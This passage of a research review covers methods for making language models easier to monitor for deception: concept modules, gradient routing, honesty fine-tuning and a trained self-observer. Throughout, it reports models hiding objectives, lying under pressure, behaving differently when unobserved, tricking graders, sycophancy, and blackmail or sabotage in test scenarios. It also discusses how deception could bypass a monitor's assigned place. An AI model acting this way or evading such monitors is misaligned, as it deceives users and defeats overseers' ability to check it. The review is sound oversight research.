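Pretraining took about 21 days on 320 A100 chips. The finished base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but all of them used at least twice as much computation. Comparing smaller models trained with and without the module is a better way to measure its effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues found that the module made performance slightly worse, and that the gap didn't grow with scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had earlier found that models with and without the module had nearly the same learning curves.

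It is less clear how much of the model's behaviour the labelled concepts explain. After instruction tuning, 89% of the size of the token scores came from the concept module, but this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. If the labelled concepts contributed 10%, the unlabelled ones 80% and the residual 10%, the figure would be 90%, yet a monitor that read only the labelled concepts would miss most of what contributed to the prediction. Removing the residual would have raised the figure to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

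The separation between labelled and unlabelled concepts also weakened at two points in training. The independence loss, for which lower is better, rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. Extra training reduced it to 1.55, but instruction tuning, which produces the model people would use and monitor, then raised it to 2.86 even though the penalty still applied. Part of the increase may reflect larger activations, since the formula doesn't adjust for their size.

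Each concept's contribution to a token's score is exact. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, therefore goes too far in objecting that such a model could look interpretable without the named concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. A weaker objection is that a concept's name may not fully describe what it contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, a problem known as concept leakage. The concept's contribution would still be calculated correctly, but someone reading the label would misunderstand the result.

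### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

Gradient routing restricts where the model can learn from certain examples, without specifying what the activations should look like. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradient by a mask as it passes back through the network. The mask's values are usually 1 to let the gradient through and 0 to block it. The whole network still helps produce the answer, but only the chosen part learns from the example.

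In one experiment, an autoencoder encoded handwritten digits as 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only the second half. The researchers trained a separate decoder that saw just the second half. This decoder could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time, so the second half held very little information about those digits.

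They then applied the method to a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", learning in the middle layers could pass through only one number in the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers hadn't routed any of them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the chosen place contains a useful feature, it also helps to predict related words, so the model is less likely to learn the feature again elsewhere.

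Absorption helps a monitor because a few labels can also capture related cases that nobody labelled. But it makes the monitor's reading less specific, since a high value might mean Texas rather than California.

In a larger experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of units. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on a test set about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general text. After brief retraining on both kinds of text, the increases were 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on general text. The units held some knowledge specific to biology, but the model also relied on them for much else, so activity in them would have been weak evidence that it was using knowledge of virology.

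Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this dependence. They switch off the reserved part whenever an example is confidently labelled as general text, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. They isolated biology this way in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Deleting the reserved part removed biology and did less damage to other knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data. The method slowed general learning by 6%. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

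*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found a larger loss in performance when it used gradient masking to separate memorised passages from general knowledge. The model was worse than a normal one even before anything was deleted, so the paper calls the method impractical. Its implementation closely followed the 2024 version, and memorised passages may be harder to separate than a subject like biology.

These models all had to be trained from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a version for existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. Hazardous text trains only a designated group of experts, and general text can't use that group. This is meant to make hazardous knowledge build up in the designated experts and decay in the others. If this works, a monitor could record how often the router sends tokens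 to the designated experts.

Cloud and colleagues suggest a similar use for gradient routing, in which strong activity in the reserved part would show that the model is using a particular capability. But their main experiments, like those of Shilov and colleagues, tested removing or controlling a capability rather than detecting its use.

### Labels for deception

Labelling an answer as deceptive is much harder than labelling a colour as red. Only 8 of Steerling-8B's 33,732 labels concern alignment, and a model assigns them by reading the text. This can work for subjects that are visible in the text. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), for example, describes finding the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them. Deception also depends on what the speaker believes. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, two models used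 the same words to deny having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A labeller who saw only the text would have to give both denials the same label.

A place trained on such labels might activate on text about deception, such as a news report on a fraud, but stay inactive when the model itself deceives someone. Developers can get better labels by instructing a model to lie, but those labels have the same confounds that affect lie probes.

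They will also miss some deception altogether. What happens to these unlabelled examples depends on the method:

| Method | Effect of a deceptive example that nobody labelled |
|---|---|
| Anchoring without repulsion | The anchor term ignores it |
| Anchoring with repulsion | Training pushes it away from the place for deception |
| Steerling-8B's concept loss | Training pushes its deception score towards 0 |
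| Gradient routing, with no label | It can train any part of the model, including the reserved part |
| Shilov and colleagues' method, with a confident "general" label | It trains only the rest of the model |

Ismail and colleagues say that a missing label in their data means "unknown", not "absent", but their loss uses a target of 0 whenever a label is missing. If the model correctly gives an unlabelled lie a score of 0.9, the loss is −log(0.1), or 2.3, when it would be 0.1 with the right label. Training would therefore lower the concept's score on the kinds of deception that people fail to notice.

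Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better if absorption brings the unlabelled lies into the reserved part. The closest test of this used an agent that moved around a small grid and could reach either a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted it to reach diamonds, but in most episodes they couldn't see which one it had reached, and the agent could detect which episodes these were. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see the result and to go to nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

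Cloud and colleagues then gave the agent two experts and used the observed episodes to train one on diamonds and the other on ghosts. When they ran only the diamond expert, the agent went for diamonds even when nobody could check. With 5% of squares observed, the agent did about as well as the other methods with 30%.

This is a good result for a simple case of misbehaving only when unobserved. However, walking to a ghost takes the same skills whether or not anyone is watching. Lies may vary much more. A lie that people can recognise, such as a false date, may have little in common with a misleading summary that contains only true statements. None of these experiments tested whether training on labels for obvious lies would also make the model represent subtle ones in the same place.

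### Information outside the assigned place

Fraser and Wielopolski's network could use only four or five numbers to represent each colour. A language model uses thousands, so anchoring deception to one direction doesn't stop the model from also representing deception elsewhere. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether their method could prevent this.

Steerling-8B's module comes after the last layer, so the output can't bypass it completely. But information about deception could still reach the output through the unlabelled concepts or the residual. It might also never reach the module in a recognisable form. Earlier layers could use the model's intention to deceive when choosing the words "the bridge is safe", and pass on only what is needed to produce those words. The module might then detect concepts for bridges and safety but not for lying.

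The independence loss can't rule out a hidden copy because it measures only linear relationships. Suppose one number in u is 0 for every honest answer, and for lies it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its average is 0 in both cases, so its covariance with lying is also 0. Yet a later step that used the number's absolute value could identify every lie.

Some bottleneck models use adversarial training to remove the named concepts from the unlabelled pathway. This may not remove them completely. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets, a newly trained classifier could still find information that the adversary had failed to detect.

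Ismail and colleagues found that probes detected concepts better from the concept module's representation than from the residual, including in larger models. They take this to mean that the module carries a signal that the residual lacks. But the module would also have an advantage if probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 on it and 0.90 on the residual, and the residual would then still contain nearly all of the signal. To measure leakage, developers need to know how well a fresh probe scores on the residual alone. Cloud and colleagues ran a similar test when they used a separate decoder on half of the digit code.

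A copy of the concept elsewhere in the model is a problem for a monitor only if the model can deceive using that copy alone, without the assigned place responding. Developers could test for this by deleting the assigned place and checking whether the model can still deceive as well as before. They would also need to check its other abilities, since Cloud and colleagues' virology result shows that deletion can damage a model generally.

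Shilov and colleagues' results on biology suggest that a model can be made to depend on the assigned place. After they deleted that place, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the performance of an ordinary model. A model trained on data that left out biology and neighbouring subjects needed just as many. A model whose knowledge had been removed after training by a standard method needed only 13 million.

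Deception may be harder than biology to confine to one part of a model. To deceive someone, a model has to work out what they believe and predict how they will react to a statement, and it needs the same abilities to explain something clearly. If developers confined these abilities to the part reserved for deception, that part would also be active during honest conversation. If they left these abilities in the rest of the model, the model might be able to lie without using the reserved part.

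## Training honesty on harmless questions

Deception is hard to label in serious cases but easy to label on a school quiz. Suppose a model says "apoptosis" is the term for cells dying from an injury, when the right word is "necrosis", and then assures the user that its answer was true. Anyone with a textbook can see that the assurance is false. Developers could train a model to report truthfully on its quiz answers and hope it will also be truthful about conduct that nobody can check.

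*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, separates honesty (whether a statement matches the model's belief) from accuracy (whether that belief is true). A model that confuses the two biological terms is inaccurate, but it is still honest if it believes its answer.

### Learning to admit wrong answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, call their version of this idea self-report fine-tuning. They used 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, for a total of 770 training examples. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it gave false answers 39% of the time and correctly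 reported whether its answers were true 96% of the time.

They then tested the model on long tasks in which it also had a secret objective, such as booking flights on one expensive airline, and instructions to keep it confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They measured the replies with the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct admissions, FP counts admissions when there was no hidden objective, and FN counts false denials. For example, suppose they question the model 200 times with a hidden objective and 200 times without. If it admits to one in 196 of the cases where it has one and in 2 of the cases where it doesn't, F1 is 392 / (392 + 2 + 4), or 0.98.

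That was the fine-tuned model's average score on the main question. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective. Li and colleagues also asked less direct questions, with two on each subject:

| Subject of the question | F1, original GPT-4.1 | F1, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
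| Compliance | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 |
| Harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 |

The low scores on harm are partly due to the tasks, since wasting money on flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful.

The model also revealed what its objectives were. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details, such as the name of the airline, and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. A probe trained to detect hidden objectives could only show whether the model had one.

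In a harder version, the model also had a decoy, an innocent second objective that it could mention if questioned. On three of the four tasks, the decoy made no difference to the details the model revealed.

The comparison with other methods has limits. A text monitor scored 0 on three of the four tasks, but Li and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that are hard for such monitors. GPT-4.1 may also reveal unusually little. Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training, revealed up to 40% of the details. It revealed all of them when the researchers started its reply with an admission that it had a secret objective, but this worked much less well when there was a decoy.

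The F1 score also depends on how common hidden objectives are, and half of the test transcripts had one. If only one agent in a thousand had one, and the model made false admissions 1% of the time (the top of the range that Li and colleagues measured), F1 would be about 0.16.

### Why the false answers matter

Li and colleagues changed parts of the training to find out why it worked. In one version, they trained the model only on the admissions, so the false answers still appeared in the conversation but the model didn't learn to produce them. It then admitted to hidden objectives much less often on two of the tasks and revealed no details about them on any task. The effect partly returned when they added an instruction to give a false answer, which made it plausible that the model would have written the false answers itself.

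This is probably because GPT-4.1 was already honest about the quiz. When asked about a false answer that someone else had written in its name, it nearly always admitted that the answer was wrong, so training on admissions left little room for improvement. Training it to give false answers, without any admissions, reduced the accuracy of its later reports from 99% to 72%.

The loss on an honest reply is −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives it, and training pushes up the log-odds of that reply in proportion to 1 − p. If we treat the two accuracies as probabilities, the push is 0.01 in one case and 0.28 in the other, or 28 times as strong. On this account, the quiz works because it first makes the model somewhat dishonest and then trains it to stop being dishonest.

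In a follow-up study, *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on-policy*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid teaching the model to say false things. They asked GPT-4.1 each question in a standard test ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. They trained one model to admit the mistakes GPT-4.1 had made on these questions. They trained another on the same questions, but with wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never chose.

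The title seems to contradict the earlier paper because the two teams use "on-policy" and "off-policy" differently. On-policy text is what the model itself would produce. Li and colleagues call their method on-policy because the model learns to give the false answers, while Chaurasia and colleagues call the same method off-policy because the false answers originally came from somewhere else.

Training the model to admit natural mistakes carried over much less well. In one test, the model was told to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake in it. Chaurasia and colleagues measured how much more often it confessed when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was 48 percentage points for the model trained on supplied wrong answers. For the one trained on natural mistakes, it was 5 points, about the same as for the original GPT-4.1. The model trained on natural mistakes also did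 much worse when asked about hidden objectives.

However, it still answered factual questions reliably. It was wrong 11% of the time on questions from another test that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. GPT-4.1 itself was wrong 9% of the time when the researchers asked it again. The model trained on supplied wrong answers was wrong 48% of the time, and the original model from *Spilling the Beans* was wrong 43% of the time.

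The difference between a natural mistake and a lie doesn't seem to explain this result. If a model believes its wrong answer, training it to say "that was false" doesn't teach it to admit something it knows, so training should work better on wrong answers it believes less. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave 13% of the time with ones it gave 65% of the time, and the results were almost the same.

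That experiment was small, and even the less believed answers were ones the model sometimes gave. The results also fit the other explanation, that natural mistakes leave the model about as honest as before, so the admissions have little dishonesty to correct. Neither study tests this explanation directly. If it is right, developers may have trouble getting the benefit of this training without damaging the model's answers.

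### Belief and truth

On school questions, a model could learn to say "yes, that was true" whenever its answer is correct, or whenever it believes its answer. Both rules fit the training data because the model usually knows the right answer. Truth could be a nuisance feature here, as obedience was for lie probes.

Li and colleagues separated truth from belief with very difficult questions, on which GPT-4.1 was wrong in all ten attempts and gave the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They made two training sets with the same answers but opposite replies:

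| Answer in the example | Does the model believe it? | Reply that matches the facts | Reply that matches belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | No | "Yes, it was true" | "No, it was false" |
| The model's usual wrong one | Yes | "No, it was false" | "Yes, it was true" |

Training the model on factually correct replies mostly eliminated its honesty about hidden objectives. Training it on replies that matched its beliefs restored much of that honesty, but not all, even though every one of those replies was factually wrong.

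Li and colleagues conclude that the training depends on belief more than on truth. The role of belief is well supported, but the role of truth is less clear. In this data, every factually correct reply is the opposite of what the model believes, so the simplest rule the model could learn from these replies is to misreport its beliefs. The experiment therefore compares honest reports with reversed ones, and a model trained on reversed reports would be expected to do badly when asked about its objectives. A better test of whether truth matters would use factually correct replies to a mix of questions, so that the replies match the model's beliefs about half the time.

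The model also became less honest about hidden objectives when the researchers introduced errors into the admissions by reversing a random 10% of the replies in the original data. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data did not weaken the effect.

### Different subjects, same relation

Admitting a wrong quiz answer and admitting a hidden objective are probably not unrelated tasks in the strict sense. The subjects differ, but both tasks require the model to compare what it has said or done with what it knows, and report the result. Unlike the 2012 method, self-report fine-tuning relies on the two tasks sharing something, as in ordinary multi-task learning. An orthogonality penalty between them could therefore remove what makes the training useful.

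The subject of the harmless questions therefore matters less than whether at least some of the correct answers depend on the variable the monitor needs, as with the question about crossing the bridge. Training a model to answer more biology questions correctly would involve the same subjects as Li and colleagues' quiz, but the answers would not depend on whether the model had said what it believed.

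Instructions given during training can change what a model learns from the same replies. Li and colleagues repeated the training with an instruction to acknowledge factual mistakes. The model revealed no details on two of the four tasks, perhaps because it learned to obey that instruction rather than to be honest more generally. When the instruction instead described an assistant who values honesty above everything else, the model revealed more details on two tasks. An instruction to insist that its answers were right, which conflicted with the training replies, led it to reveal more on only one task. These experiments don't give a reliable rule for predicting whether the same examples will teach a narrow habit or a broader one.

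### Honesty or disobedience?

A confession in this test is also ambiguous, because the model had instructions to keep its objective secret. It could confess because it had become more honest or because it had become worse at following instructions.

To measure obedience separately, Li and colleagues wrote 247 cases, none involving lying, in which a system instruction conflicts with a user's request. The original GPT-4.1 followed the system instruction 72% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 61%. Training on the false answers caused this drop, which Li and colleagues think contributed to the confessions but probably isn't the main reason for them.

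The other experiments support this view. The two training sets about difficult questions contain the same answers and differ only in the replies, yet one produced far more confessions than the other. Reversing 10% of the replies also reduced confessions, though the false answers stayed the same. If disobedience learned from false answers fully explained the confessions, changing the replies should have had little effect. A test in which honesty doesn't require breaking an instruction would give clearer evidence.

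The model did not score significantly lower on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge once the researchers told it to reason step by step. But it gives false answers to 43% of the factual questions it used to get right, so a company could not release it.

Li and colleagues therefore tried using the fine-tuned model only as an auditor. The original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the fine-tuned model then replaced it in the conversation and answered the questions. It scored 0.90 and 0.93 on the two questions about hidden objectives, slightly below the earlier results. It revealed fewer details, and decoys misled it more easily.

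The auditor had not done the task itself, but it succeeded with access to the secret instructions in the conversation. In the main experiment, the model admitted to objectives whether or not it had achieved them. These results help show that the replies described instructions the model had received, which a developer with access to the full conversation could read directly.

The experiment is a useful test of whether a model will disclose something it has reasons to hide. An objective that a model acquired in training would be harder to report, since it might not be stated anywhere in the conversation. Li and colleagues point out that a model could even pursue such an objective without being able to describe it.

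### Other ways to train honest reports

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025), OpenAI tried training models to follow their normal answer with a confession, a separate report on whether they did anything wrong. A second language model scored the report for accuracy. The aim was to keep the confession free of any pressures that might reward dishonesty in the answer.

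Joglekar and colleagues used confessions in many of their training environments instead of writing a special quiz. The trained model confessed somewhat better on new kinds of misconduct. But the starting model, a version of GPT-5, already confessed fairly well, and a check of its mistakes found no deliberate omissions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more thorough reports rather than more honest ones, though thorough reports can still be very useful to a monitor.

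In another experiment, a model learned to trick a weak grader about how many words it had put in each line. It also learned to confess, and by the end it confessed nearly every time. This is closer to what developers worry about, because the dishonesty arose during training without anyone asking for it. The researchers did not run the same training without confessions, so it is unclear how much the confession training helped.

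*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (Wang et al., 2025, Anthropic) compared several methods in five settings where models say things they seem to believe are false. General honesty fine-tuning raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, and training on self-reports alone raised it to 52%. Three of the five settings used models that the researchers had trained to lie about something unrelated to the honesty training. Wang and colleagues also tried training models to always be honest in a specially marked part of the reply. This worked no better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking it to use the marked part.

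Results from models trained to lie need careful interpretation because the models may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the new claim, or it might produce the sentence out of habit. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, covered seven families of such models and found that most showed only limited evidence of the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If such a model makes more true statements after honesty training, the training could have removed a lie, but it could also have restored an old belief or broken a habit.

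Training models directly on questions about their own lies has generalised less well. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic got open models to tell lies in 12 settings and then trained the same models to answer "did you lie?" After training on half of the kinds of lie, the models did well on those kinds but generalised poorly to the rest. These examples were much closer to serious lies than a biology quiz is, so similarity of subject is a poor guide to how far honesty training will generalise.

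### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they trained models to behave ethically. They tested Claude models in fictional situations where the models could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

Training the model on thousands of similar situations in which it behaves well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples that also included the model's ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as many of these examples, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

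The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model doesn't have to act, and nobody threatens to shut it down. Training on just 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, where training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct.

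Here too, the subject of the examples mattered less than what they required of the model. Kutasov and colleagues tried leaving out the last step in making the advice data, in which Claude rewrites each response to better fit Anthropic's written principles. The rate of misconduct rose to 19%, although the conversations still covered the same kinds of dilemma. The researchers think the method works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour, but say they do not fully understand it.

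Training on test-like cases made the model look much safer on the test but left its conduct elsewhere largely unchanged, so the test became a worse way to detect misconduct. Training on advice about a user's dilemma is less likely to weaken the test because such advice doesn't resemble it.

Developers therefore have good reason to hope that some training on harmless questions will affect serious cases, but they have to test each dataset on cases very different from those it contains. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, and that the methods could be less effective on more capable models.

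### Honest reports and readable representations

Honest reports are useful to a monitor even if nothing inside the model becomes easier to read. Outside auditors can also use them without access to the model's activations, which they often lack. But a rise in honest reports is not evidence that the model now represents honesty more clearly, because training could change only how the model uses information it already represents.

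For instance, suppose one direction in the activations has the value h = 1 when the model has a hidden objective and h = 0 when it doesn't. The model admits to an objective with log-odds of k·h + c, where k measures how much the reply depends on h, and c is its general willingness to admit to one. Training could change k and c as follows:

| | k | c | Admits when it has an objective | Admits when it has none |
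|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | −5 | 2% | 1% |
| After | 8 | −4 | 98% | 2% |

With equal numbers of both cases, F1 rises from 0.04 to 0.98. The activations have not changed, so a probe that reads h works exactly as well after training as before. Conversely, training could make h much easier to read while a very low c kept the model from admitting anything.

Some evidence suggests that answers and activations do differ in this way. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, asked an open model with 32 billion parameters to infer the gender of bloggers from their writing. They selected 34 responses that argued persuasively for the wrong gender. A linear probe on the activations just before each response identified the right gender 74% of the time. The sample is small, and the probe was trained on the bloggers' true genders, so the result shows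 that the activations contained information about gender but not that the model believed the right answer.

Africa and Pfau also trained models on such wrong answers to see whether dishonesty would spread. This mostly had the same effects on unrelated tests as training on true answers. Even the persuasive false answers had only a weak effect, which appeared on questions about censored topics in China but not on the MASK test. So training a model on either true or false answers need not change its honesty elsewhere.

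A model's reports about itself can also depend on the wording of the question. Models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about Claude's principles gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. A monitor that relied on one wording could miss answers that another would elicit.

None of these honesty-training studies compares activations before and after training to see whether deception became easier to detect in them. Li and colleagues suggest studying how their method changes the weights and activations, but GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so outside researchers can't do this. They could instead repeat the training on an open model and fit fresh probes to the original and trained versions, using kinds of deception the quiz doesn't cover. Because fine-tuning alone can change what a probe detects, they would also need a comparison model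 trained on the same quiz answers with some of the admissions reversed. If the probes improved only after training on honest admissions, that would be evidence that this training made the model's representation of deception easier to read. If only the model's reports improved, developers could question it more effectively but would still need a better way to check its answers against its activations.

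## Training a model to answer questions about itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) is the closest test so far of whether auxiliary tasks can make a model easier to monitor. Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to answer questions about its own behaviour. Many of the questions were harmless, such as how its next reply would begin. After this training, monitors that read the model's activations were better on average at detecting its misconduct than before, even though they had not been part of the training.

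### The observer

Chat models learn from conversations in which markers show whether each passage comes from the user or the assistant. The researchers added two more roles, one for questions about the assistant and one for an "observer" that answers them in the third person. The assistant and the observer use the same weights.

A developer can question the observer after the user's message, to predict what the assistant will do, or after the assistant's reply, to find out what it did. The assistant never sees these exchanges. In one example, the assistant falsely told a user that it had run some code, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer identified the claim as false.

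Training started with about 50,000 written examples, half of them about predicting behaviour. The researchers collected five of the assistant's replies to each prompt, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote questions whose answers fitted at least four of the five. In one example, the user asks how long Ethan will take to row 840 feet, and the observer has to predict the first words of the assistant's reply.

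For the other half, the researchers told the assistant to show one of 500 traits, most of them personas or ways of speaking, such as talking like a pirate. They then deleted this instruction from the conversation and trained the observer to answer questions about the reply. In one case, the assistant was playing a disappointed museum educator when a user asked for text in lowercase. The observer had to explain that the assistant used lowercase but treated the request as a sign of cultural decline.

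Some of these examples concern misconduct. The researchers asked for a few traits that involve deliberate dishonesty, and for questions a reviewer might ask, such as whether a reply was truthful or manipulative. The behaviour predictions have less to do with dishonesty, but training on them alone still produced an observer with a mean AUROC of 0.878 on the misconduct tests. Training on hidden traits alone gave 0.890, and an equal mix of the two gave slightly over 0.90.

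A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the observer reasons before it answers and earns a reward for accuracy. Some questions asked how often the assistant would behave in a certain way if someone edited the prompt. If the observer predicts a frequency p and the measured frequency is y, the reward is

1 − (p − y)²

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 2 of 10 replies to the edited prompt. The researchers adjust this to y = 0.23, because ten replies give only a rough estimate. A prediction of 20% then scores 0.999, and a prediction of 80% scores 0.67. Other questions were multiple choice, with wrong options that described how four other models had answered the same prompt. The observer therefore had to know how this particular assistant behaves, not just how a typical one would.

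Because the two roles share weights, training the observer can also change the assistant. To limit this, the researchers mixed in on-policy distillation, in which the model answers ordinary prompts as the assistant and training moves its probability for each token towards the original model's. This preserved most of the assistant's abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, its score fell from 66.8% to 64.1% without reasoning and barely changed with reasoning. But the assistant's behaviour still drifted. For example, the median length of its replies to a sample of the behaviour-prediction prompts fell from 178 words to 140.

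### Results on misconduct

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct and used the assistant's behaviour to decide which cases were positive. For sycophancy, they asked the assistant whether the author of an online post was in the wrong, then asked again with the user stating the opposite opinion. They counted the case as sycophantic if at least four of five new replies adopted the user's view. For lies under pressure, they asked a chemistry or biology question with and without a statement that the user wanted to cause harm. They counted the answer as a lie if it reliably changed when the statement was included.

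The other tests covered cheating on coding tasks, false claims to have run code or to be human, and "value leakage". In one value leakage case, the assistant estimates how many spots all the world's giraffes have, and its estimates shift when a donation to a good or bad cause depends on the number.

The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907. A version of the assistant fine-tuned for general honesty reached 0.864, or 0.884 with an honesty prompt. GLM-5.3, a larger model used as a text monitor, reached 0.828, and the original assistant reached 0.776 when asked directly about its conduct.

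These scores come from the probabilities each model gave to fixed answers before it did any reasoning. When the observer reasoned and then stated a percentage, it scored 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 afterwards, about the same as GLM-5.3 with reasoning. The written examples therefore account for nearly all of the observer's advantage.

The observer's lead was largest on sycophancy and value leakage. Both tests are about what the assistant would have done if the prompt had been different, which is similar to the behaviour predictions the observer was trained on. In judging whether the assistant had lied, the observer matched the best alternative or did slightly worse. So these results are better evidence that the training improves self-prediction than lie detection.

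### Does it help to share weights?

The observer processes the conversation with the same weights as the assistant, so unlike an external text monitor, it can use the activations that led to the assistant's reply. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the observer's examples. They report mean AUROCs of 0.684 for Inkling-Small and 0.647 for Nemotron 3 Super, although the best Inkling-Small run in their detailed results has 0.663.

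Shared weights may not explain all of this large gap. GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without any of this training, and the original Qwen model scored 0.793 when it read the conversations as plain text. The two larger models may have been poor monitors before the training, or the training may have made them worse. Comparing how much each model gained from the training would be fairer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to predict the results of two kinds of experiment on Qwen3-8B. In one, they removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. In the other, they replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations on one sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", with its activations on another, such as "Rome is the capital of". The table shows how often each model correctly predicted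 both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Model making the predictions | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Both trained models are about the same size and learned from the same explanations, so Qwen's advantage probably comes from its access to its own processing. The low scores without training suggest that a model has to learn to use this access.

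Li, Guo and colleagues also trained several models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Two close relatives of that model did about as well as the model itself, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse. The larger model improved greatly when the researchers first learned a translation between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than using the same model, so developers might be able to use a close relative of the assistant as its observer.

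The observer could do all of this by predicting the assistant well, without introspecting in the human sense. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the addition. He finds the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. Good prediction is enough for monitoring if the observer has learned enough to predict the misconduct, but it might not be enough to detect an intention that has never affected the assistant's outputs.

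### Other monitors also improved

One of the other monitors was an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike a linear probe, which scores one property, an oracle can attempt any question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Activation Oracles* on a model fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, which gave the user hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word from the model's activations.

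After training the observer, the researchers collected new replies from the changed assistant and tested all the monitors again:

| Monitor | Original assistant | Assistant after observer training |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 0.892 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 0.849 |
| GLM-5.3 as a text monitor | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The assistant also got better at monitoring its own conversations when it read them as plain text. Misbehavior did not become more frequent, so it doesn't explain the gains. For instance, the assistant lied under pressure in 37 of 4,157 cases, compared with 46 before.

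Most monitors got better at detecting sycophancy, lies under pressure and value leakage, but worse at detecting cheating in code and false claims to have run code or to be human. The result for cheating is very uncertain because the original test had only 20 positive and 20 negative cases. With so few cases, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05.

### Why monitoring became easier

The researchers suggest that the assistant's behaviour may have become easier to recognise from the text, that the observer's ability to report on the assistant may have spread to the assistant itself, or that the activations may have become easier to read. Only the last explanation would support the idea that auxiliary tasks create better features for probes.

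The results for sycophancy help to compare the explanations, because the researchers also tested an assistant with honesty fine-tuning:

| Monitor | Original | After honesty training | After observer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.902 |
| Assistant reading the conversation as text | 0.608 | 0.752 | 0.838 |
| GLM-5.3 as a text monitor | 0.697 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
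| Activation oracle | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.829 |

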